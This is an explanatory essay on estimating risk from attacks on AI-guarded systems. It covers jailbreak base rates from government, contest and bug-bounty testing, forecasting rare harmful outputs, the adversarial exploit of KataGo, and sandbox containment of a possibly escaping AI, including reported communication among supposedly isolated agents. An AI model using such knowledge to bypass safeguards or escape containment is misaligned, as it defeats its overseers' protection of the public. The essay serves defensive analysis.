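Some researchers want to use proofs to control AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. In a 2024 paper, David Dalrymple and colleagues called this approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a claim that harm is impossible. Max Tegmark and Steve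 Omohundro had argued in 2023 that proofs are the only reliable way to control such systems, because even a far more intelligent opponent cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

A formal proof can show what is impossible within a model. Critics object that nobody can write an adequate model of the physical and human world, or say precisely what counts as harm. Heiser argues more narrowly that nobody can prove a kernel's specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal. The seL4 developers likewise say that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check them by other means. Their kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and they understood its purpose very well. A specification that forbids harm to people would need to cover medicine, politics and the bribery of guards.

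Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possible behaviour, and the proof then has to work for the whole range. For example, a model might place no limits on what the guard does. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but leaves fewer actions that the AI can prove safe, and too wide a range may leave it unable to do anything useful. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks with clear boundaries, such as checking which commands an AI may send to a machine. Even there, the range covers only the quantities included in the model. A model can allow for any command on the cable and still leave out the radio signals that the computer's memory chips give off.

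## How often do red teams break AI safeguards?

No AI company can prove that its model will refuse to help a criminal. Companies train their models to turn down dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a conversation if it looks harmful. They then hire red teams to attack these safeguards. A jailbreak is a method of getting past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of harmful requests.

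Suppose the company wants an AI model to read every update before staff carry it to the signing server, and to reject any file that contains malicious code. An attacker could hide text in a file to persuade the model to approve it. Red teams have tried similar attacks many times, so the signing-server team can look for a base rate in their results.

### Every system so far

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government testing. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The institute had studied more than 30 models by then. Even if it had tried to jailbreak only ten of them, Laplace's rule of succession would put its chance of breaking the next one at 11/12, or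 92%.

The time red teams need to break safeguards has changed much more than whether they succeed. The institute compared two models released six months apart. In the first, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Finding one in the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

These two models don't represent the whole industry, and some recent ones were still broken by basic, widely available jailbreaks. The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the subject of the request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose files anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

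Red teams kept breaking safeguards in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May the news site The Decoder reported that the institute had taken six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

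### Success per attempt and per system

Public contests produce far more attempts than a small group of experts can. In 2025 the company Gray Swan AI and the UK institute published the results of a contest to attack 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act for a user. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and a little over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. But nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

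Both figures are correct, and a safety case could quote either. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts vary in quality and attackers learn from their failures. Still, a low success rate per attempt provides little assurance when attackers can easily make many attempts.

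The UK AI Security Institute also used attacks from the contest to check whether more capable models were harder to break. It measured capability with a test of difficult science questions, and scores on that test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks a model's resistance depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into defending it.

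### Hours without a break

Developers often report how long a system has withstood attack. In early 2025 Anthropic said that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. It then ran a week-long public challenge with eight levels, using a version that refused fewer harmless requests. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, at least one with a universal jailbreak.

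The two results are consistent. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success show with 95% confidence only that the average rate is below one success per 1,000 hours. At anything near that rate, another 3,700 hours could easily produce a success. The calculation also treats every hour as equally useful, although an expert's seventh hour on a problem may be more productive than the first hour of seven beginners. The second test also used a more permissive version than the first.

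Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a similar record. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it said that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. The UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that governments, outside firms and its own staff had tested the model for thousands of hours in total, and that it expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

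That statement came three days after the release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards, and the US government responded by banning foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safeguard bypass that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and considered the bypass minor. It trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. As of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

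OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, equal to about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. Yet the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

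### Forecasting from near misses

A red team that records only successes loses information, because a failed attack may have come close. An AI model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the next try.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, generated by always choosing the most likely next word. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the best performer, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

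In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such small probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a short test. For each request, let p be the chance that one answer is harmful. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest p a developer should expect among n requests.

To predict Q(n) for a large n, they borrow from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of cases above a high score falls roughly in a straight line:

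ln P(score > s) = as + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share equal to 1/n and solving for Q gives

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k),

where C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a. Since a is negative, k is positive, and Q rises towards 1 as n grows.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests, and p is the probability that a request produces a harmful answer. One request in 100 has a p of at least 10^−8, and the worst of the 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, as the number of requests grows from 100 to 1,000. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a p of 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 will have a p of 10^−1. A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, even though, on this pattern, one of the next 99,000 requests would produce a harmful answer about one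 time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another AI model, for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

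The average error across the main set of forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact answer, because calculating it takes little computation. In a smaller test that counted any answer with useful instructions, the forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest p would pass 50%.

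A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a model that passed a small trial is ready for millions of ordinary users. The forecast can't predict a new kind of attack, because the method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. The line fitted to the ten highest scores describes the extremes of that source, but a new kind of attack has its own distribution of scores, which the old scores contain no information about. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change p by several orders of magnitude.

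### Superhuman players with a hole

A good record can be badly misleading, as Go programs have shown. The best ones play far better than any human, but they can still be exploited. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by researchers at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes training a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they are trained to resist an opponent.

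Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker at Go, but it won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Strong players had no reason to consider this strategy, because a competent human would see the danger. But people could copy it once they knew about it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

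KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it had little practice with such positions. Its superhuman record reflected its average performance in the kinds of games good players play, but an attacker can choose to play a different kind. Letting KataGo examine up to 10 million positions before a move made the attack harder but did not stop it. The attack also worked on two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, so checking one program against another might not have revealed the problem.

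KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that version and two other defences. The retrained program resisted the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat it in about 90% of games. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and retraining the program for nine rounds, and the next attacker still won about 80% of games. Replacing the program's neural network with a different type didn't solve the problem either. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defenders had failed to fix a weakness they already knew about.

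Published defences for AI systems have mostly failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Which record to use

One AI model can belong to several reference classes, each with its own base rate. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these costs differ between models by a factor of more than 100. These results look very different from those of the other 2026 tests.

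| Model | Attacker | Effort | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI's automated tools | $58 | Found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI's automated tools | Under $300 | Found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI's automated tools | Estimated at over $14,000 | None found |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | UK institute's experts | Some within hours | Found in every round |
| GPT-5.5 | UK institute's experts | 6 hours | Found |
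| Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI's automated tools | Estimated at over $14,000 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Bug bounty | Over 1,000 hours | None found |

FAR.AI, an independent group, attacked GPT-5.6 and found no universal jailbreak, but government experts broke the model's safeguards in every round of their testing. The experts attacked earlier versions of the safeguards, and OpenAI fixed what they found. The experts also tested long cyber tasks, while FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI warns that its results don't certify any model as secure.

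The definition of a break can change the rate too. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, based partly on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have counted as serious in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. On this scale, the rate of serious breaks can fall as freely available tools improve, even if the safeguards are no better. The scale makes sense for measuring harm, but a reader who wants to know how often safeguards fail also needs the count of all breaks.

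None of these rates measures how often attackers find channels nobody had imagined. Every weakness found in FAR.AI's tests belonged to a known class of attack with a known defence, whereas the UK institute's seven-hour attack was new. The number of breaks alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a safety case would be more useful if it also reported how many breaks surprised the people who built the defences.

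Hours without a universal jailbreak are the wrong measure for the signing-server team, because an attacker needs the model to approve only one malicious file, and a narrow trick is enough. The contest is a closer match because it counted individual rule-breaking actions. If the attacker could slip one malicious file into each of three updates a month, and each file had the contest's 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one approval in a year would be about 70%.

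An attacker who can use the same model elsewhere doesn't have to practise on the company's server. They can fail thousands of times in private and submit only a file that has already worked. The team can expect the model to catch careless attackers, but shouldn't lower its risk estimate much for an attacker who has time to prepare.

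## How much does a smarter attacker change the estimate?

The records so far come from human experts, contest entrants, fuzzers and the AI models of 2025 and 2026. The signing-server team needs a figure for next year, when attackers will have better models. A more capable attacker will probably do better against the listed channels, and researchers have begun to measure by how much. It may also find more unlisted channels, but people disagree widely about how many more.

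### Moves nobody listed and moves nobody would recognise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher who wrote many of Arbital's entries, distinguishes two ways an opponent can exceed our imagination. In one, the opponent is cognitively uncontainable, which means we can't think through all of its options, so it can do things that never occurred to us. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making them. A weaker player can't predict the moves but can still predict the result of the game.

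The agent may find attacks that people miss by searching where they don't look, even if it isn't smarter overall. The program that beat KataGo was worse at Go than a human amateur, and people could understand its strategy once they saw it.

Strong uncontainability is an agent's ability to win by strategies we would not recognise as effective even if shown them. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, even if they hadn't thought of it themselves. But they could study an accurate drawing of an air conditioner without seeing any reason to build it. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. Lowering the pressure then makes the fluid cold enough to absorb heat from the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature wouldn't expect this to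 work.

For the signing-server team, the distinction determines how much a larger review would help. If a channel is merely unlisted, one more reviewer might spot it, and everyone else would then agree that it was a problem. If it depends on facts that no reviewer knows, the reviewers could look at the attack and approve it. A reviewer who didn't know that memory chips can act as a radio transmitter might see a program reading memory in an odd pattern and think it was inefficient. Kocher's timing attack was a milder case. Engineers who expected timing to reveal very little might have dismissed the plan, but a few pages of statistics could have changed their minds.

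An agent can be uncontainable in one domain and not in another. The best possible tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Arbital notes that this assumes the player can't act outside the game, for example by paying a bystander to punch its opponent. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. A problem can be very hard without being rich, for example if it has one good solution and all other options are equally bad.

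Greater intelligence doesn't improve an attacker's guesses at a random 128-bit key when the attacker learns only whether each guess is right. A guess with 127 correct bits fails in the same way as one with none, so the attacker gets no hint about what to try next. But greater intelligence can help the attacker find another way to get the key, such as a measurement that reveals one bit at a time.

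### Limits on any intellect

Yudkowsky gives two arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains are rich and only partly understood. The main example is human psychology, which is complicated and which people have often exploited in ways that surprised others. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have foreseen what biologically identical people in the 20th could do, and that there is little reason to think ours is the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature.

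He also gives two arguments against it. The first is that some domains seem to be well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely and know why they hold, so we can be confident that no intellect will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. The second comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. If physics allowed travel faster than light, the puzzle would be even harder to explain, which is weak evidence that physics doesn't allow it. But this argument only applies to very powerful technologies, because astronomers couldn't see any trace of something like a new way to get a key out of a computer.

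The historical argument compares more than intelligence, because people in the 20th century also had another thousand years of experiments, instruments and written records. A brilliant person in the year 950 would have had trouble inventing the air conditioner by thought alone. An attacker also has to find out how a particular guard reacts to a bribe or how much a particular chip's power consumption varies. Thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, but the remaining ones take time and someone may notice them.

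Random noise also limits what an attacker can learn. Detecting a small difference in noisy timings requires averaging many of them, and the number needed grows with the square of the noise, which is why random delays slow Kocher's attack so much. Better statistics can use each measurement more efficiently but can't extract information that the measurement doesn't contain. The signing server produces only three signatures a month, so collecting the 250 timings in Kocher's laboratory test would take almost seven years. A smarter attacker might instead look for a less noisy signal or trick the staff into signing more files.

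Computation is limited too. A smarter attacker still can't practically try every 128-bit key, but this protects a scheme only if there is no shortcut. HAWK's designers relied on there being none, and an AI model found one. The secrecy of a one-time pad doesn't depend on that assumption.

Known physics rules out some attacks entirely. The signing key can't leave the room unless something carries it, such as an electric current, a sound, a radio wave or a person. But people who know the laws of physics can still fail to predict everything a complicated device will do. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with the Castle Bravo bomb, whose designers overlooked a reaction that known physics allowed. The signing-server team could likewise name every possible carrier and still miss a way of using one.

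Sceptics also object that "it will think of something" can be said of any defence. It applies to a server in a locked room and to one on a park bench, so it can't help anyone choose between them. The same reasoning would imply that a genius can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. The claim should change an estimate only when there is evidence that the domain is rich and poorly understood. It is therefore a good reason to worry about the people who run the signing server, but a much weaker one to worry that someone will guess its key.

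Yudkowsky leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence that a sealed computer sandbox contained an AI with no rich output channels, even under the best conditions, is more like 20% or 80%. Neither is enough by itself for a safety case with a 1% limit on the yearly risk, so the company needs good evidence about the AI's behaviour as well as about the sandbox. With 80% confidence in the sandbox, the chance that the AI would try to escape and cause a breach that year has to be at most 5%, since 20% × 5% = 1%. With 20% confidence, it has to be at most 1.25%. Isolation can also fail in practice. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with one another.

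### When defenders get smarter too

A better attacker is less dangerous if defenders improve at the same rate. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone in 2030, starting with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defences hardly change.

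Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many bugs. But if software developers have one too, they can run it before each release and leave nothing for the attacker to find. Buterin therefore expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, at least for critical software whose purpose is easy to define. Buterin adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not write code free of such bugs, superintelligence would have to be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

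The argument about biological weapons is similar. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would instead infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. This calculation assumes that the three measures work independently and that the attacker doesn't design a disease to get around them.

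Buterin suggests that such defences might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, by creating a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail. He doesn't claim they would keep people safe in an all-out attack. If he is right, defenders don't have to rule out every unimagined attack, as long as the attacker can't be confident of success. This requires that the AI doesn't control most local security forces, can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and can't persuade people not to defend themselves. If most countries use the same security software, a single flaw could let the AI disable the defences of all of them at once.

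The evidence for a long-run advantage for defenders is thin. Buterin's trend of falling bug rates comes from a survey produced by an AI research tool. AI also found decades-old flaws in Firefox, which fits the prediction of a dangerous transition, and in that case the defenders had early access to the tool. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that AIs would find and exploit any vulnerability in anything, and that defences had to improve very fast. His advice is compatible with Buterin's long-run view. Crowdfund Insider reports that in September Buterin was still optimistic about long-term cybersecurity and saw the transition as the main problem.

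Yudkowsky doubts that people will build the defences in time. In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, which he wrote before reading Buterin's argument, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. His question is a fair warning that a possible defence may not exist when people need it, but one missing product doesn't show how often that happens.

Others in the 2025 debate traced the disagreement to two ways of looking at a system, which Gwern contrasts in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*. A mathematician tries to describe a program more and more abstractly until it is obviously correct, while a hacker ignores the abstract description and looks at what the program is physically made of. Gwern's examples include Bill Mason, a burglar who avoided a hotel office's well-guarded door by entering the suite next door and cutting through the back of a closet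 with a drywall knife.

Gwern also describes a weakness that the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in locks that open with either an ordinary key or a master key. Each pin separately accepts either the ordinary key's height or the master key's, so someone with an ordinary key can work out the master key one pin at a time. For a lock with five pins and ten possible heights per pin, this takes at most 45 tries (nine other heights for each of five pins). A locksmith who counted all 100,000 possible keys would overestimate the work by a factor of more than 2,000.

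A mathematician can prove that software is secure if the processor works as described, but a hacker can then attack the processor. Some people argued in reply to the hackers that what matters in practice is how much each measure improves the odds. Knowing this is enough to choose between two locks, but the signing server's directors also have to compare the remaining risk with their limit.

### A long border and an unknown tunnel

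*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia" and treats it as the easier half of security. The harder half matters more when defenders don't know what the attack surface includes.

Suppose patrols cover 90 kilometres of a 100-kilometre border. A clever smuggler will head for the other ten, but the commander knows where they are and can work out the cost of guarding them. If there is also a tunnel the defenders don't know about, the commander can guard all 100 kilometres, report complete coverage and still not stop a smuggler who uses the tunnel. An unknown attack surface is therefore worse than a large known one, even against the same opponent.

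Go's rules are completely known, and a computer can list every legal move, yet KataGo's developers missed a strategy that beat their superhuman program. This gives some support to the view that a very large attack surface and a smarter opponent explain the problem well enough, without any special kind of uncertainty. But researchers could then train new attackers against KataGo and measure how often they won. The signing-server team has no comparable way to measure its success against channels it can't describe.

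### When the attacker chooses last

Even when defenders have listed every target, ordinary risk analysis can mislead them about an attacker who learns and adapts. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment based on methods from nuclear reactor safety. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the assessment divided an attack into 17 stages, such as choosing a target and choosing one of 28 biological agents. Experts gave each possible choice a probability, as if terrorists chose at random.

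The council's reviewers called this a basic mistake in their 2008 report. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) applies the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have thought attackers unlikely to target the World Trade Center and unlikely to use planes as a weapon, and multiplying those small probabilities would have made the attack look insignificant. But the attackers made those choices together because they suited a goal. The department's model let later probabilities depend on earlier choices, so in principle it could have represented such a plan, but experts still had to guess what the attackers would choose. The reviewers recommended models that calculate which action would best serve an attacker's aims.

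Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate the difference with two targets. An attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would reduce deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which would reduce deaths at either to 200,000.

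If the attacker knows only these percentages, they will choose B, so the defender should protect B heavily. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. With B heavily protected, the expected number of deaths is

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000.

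With both targets lightly protected, it is

(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000.

Light protection for both is now better. Compared with no defence, it saves 576,000 lives instead of 540,000. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and chooses A when both would work. The probabilities they give lead to these expected deaths:

| Defence | No useful research | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
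|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out might choose the row with the smallest worst case, which is light protection for both. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust choice. It adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can do no useful research, but prevents 198,000 if the attacker can research both plans. A successful attack is more likely when the attacker can research both plans, although Brown and Cox say that risk is lowest then because the attacker sometimes gives up. The chance of an attempt falls to 72%, but every attempt succeeds, whereas an attacker without research always tries and succeeds 60% of the time.

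Research helps an attacker more when there are more channels to investigate. Suppose there are n possible plans, each with an independent chance p of working. An attacker who picks one blindly succeeds with probability p. One who can tell in advance which plans would work succeeds whenever at least one does, with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5% and there are 13 plans, the blind attacker succeeds 5% of the time and the informed one 49%. Adding 13 plans that the defender never listed leaves the blind attacker's chance at 5% but raises the informed attacker's to 74%. These figures are only illustrative, and the gain would be smaller if the same weakness made several plans work. They show why unlisted channels matter most against the attackers who are best at investigating them.

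An attacker can also use the defenders' analysis. If defenders publish a ranking of five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who expects them to guard against the top two might choose the third, so publishing the ranking would have made it wrong. An attacker who can't tell which plans would work might instead try the attack the defenders consider most likely to succeed.

Past success rates can mislead defenders when attackers differ in skill. Brown and Cox give an invented example:

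| Attackers | Plan A succeeded | Plan B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against plan A. But plan B works almost twice as often for both groups, and looks harder only because ordinary attackers made most of the attempts at it. If the new defences push everyone towards plan B, the success rate in each group will nearly double. Red-team records can have the same problem, since a contest's average success rate combines experts and beginners. A new AI model that gave beginners the skills of experts could raise that average without any change in the defences.

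Brown and Cox quote risk analysts who defended the Department of Homeland Security's approach. These analysts see no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and that of an accident, because both depend on what the analyst currently knows. The two-target example partly supports them, since ordinary probability gives the right answer once the calculation includes the attacker's research. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox add that a defender may be unable to assign a probability to the attacker's choice if the attacker can distinguish situations that look identical to the defender. The defender could still use a range of probabilities. But even the robust choice, light protection for both A and B, would do nothing against a third plan that the defender had never considered.

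### What a gap in ability is worth

When the attacker is an AI model, researchers can vary its ability and count its successes. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The attackers used four existing jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers measured the models' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

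More capable attackers succeeded more often, and their average success rose roughly in a straight line with their exam scores. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell rapidly once the target's score exceeded that of the strongest attacker. To describe the gap, the researchers converted each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), a quantity called the logit, and subtracted the target's result from the attacker's. They then fitted a curve for each target. Their typical curve is

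logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If both models score the same, the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 80% and the target 62%, it rises to 68%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 9%. If the signing-server team's company never updates the model that checks its files, a new generation of attacking models could more than double the success rate, even without any new kind of attack.

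These percentages are too uncertain to use directly in a safety case. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of their safety training, and the researchers left them out when fitting the trend for targets. The Llama result is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability explains little of the variation in robustness, although the institute used different attacks and a different exam.

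Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red teams will become less effective as models surpass human ability. They represent a human attacker by an exam score of 89.8% and assume that existing methods remain typical. But people can invent new methods and reuse a trick that worked on one request for another. The UK institute's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in leading models in 2026, more than a year after the study appeared.

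Because the study used the same four methods throughout, it measures how much ability improves an attack on a known channel. Nobody has a similar curve for how many new channels an attacker finds. The team can still decide where a smarter attacker should raise its estimate most. Being smarter barely helps an attacker guess a random key, and even a smarter attacker can collect only 36 timings a year from the server's signatures. Such an attacker could gain far more by studying the staff who carry the memory sticks, because they have many habits the team has never listed and an attacker can observe them outside the building.

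## Can design reduce risk from attacks nobody has named?

A smarter attacker may find channels the signing-server team would never list, but the team can change the server so that fewer of them work. Removing its network card, for example, defeats every attack that needs a network, including ones nobody has invented. NASA-funded researchers similarly saw that repairs prompted by one accident also protected against others.

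### Removing what an attacker could use

The server reads each update from a memory stick, so it needs code to handle the stick and open the file. But it only needs to sign the file's hash, a 32-byte fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Staff could calculate the hash on another computer, type it into the server as 64 characters and photograph the signature from the screen. This is practical for three updates a month. An infected stick or a malformed file could then no longer reach the server, and any 32 bytes that staff typed in would be a possible hash.

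The drawback is that the server can't check what it is signing, so someone who takes over the computer that calculates the hashes could get a malicious file signed. Staff would need to calculate each hash on two or three different computers and compare the results.

Limiting what comes out of a machine can work against any attacker. Suppose a machine holds a random 128-bit password and answers only yes or no. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so after n answers the chance of guessing the password is at most

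2^(n − 128).

After 36 answers, the chance of guessing the password is about 1 in 5 × 10^27, even for a superintelligent attacker who wrote the machine's software. But the limit has to account for everything the attacker can observe. If the attacker can also distinguish 1,000 different response times, each answer can carry about 11 bits, and 12 answers could reveal the whole password.

### Layers and shared causes

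Defence in depth means using several protections, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a lock and an alarm each fail to stop 10% of intruders. If they fail independently, both fail 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time.

They may also have a common-cause failure, such as a power cut that disables both. Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model for this problem. If each layer fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both layers, then

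P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p and β both at 10%, the shared cause contributes 1% and independent failures 0.81%, for a total of about 1.8%, nearly double the original figure. A third layer would reduce the total to about 1.1%, but adding more similar layers could never bring it below 1%.

Shared causes matter even more when the layers are reliable. If each layer fails once in 1,000 times, two independent layers fail together once in a million. If 10% of the failures have a shared cause, both layers fail together about once in 10,000 times.

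PTC's *Beta Factor Model* calls this the most basic model of common-cause failure, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say it has become the usual choice because IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, covers it. American nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models that estimate separately how often a cause disables two components, three components and so on.

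The measured shares can be well below 10%. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one estimate for pairs of motor-driven pumps, in which about 1.1% of the events where a pump fails to start affect both pumps. For failures with environmental causes, such as fire or debris, the share is about 3.5%. Common-cause events in the American database fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. This decline is good for safety but leaves analysts less data for estimating the shares.

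Nobody was trying to make these pumps fail, but an attacker can look for a shared cause of failure and use it. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker can find and use one, the chance of getting past both layers is at least 5%, however rarely each layer fails by accident. That chance is higher for a smarter attacker. The team should therefore look for anything its layers have in common, such as a power supply, a supplier or a guard with keys to both doors.

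### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Using separate designers doesn't guarantee that layers will fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested 28th program.

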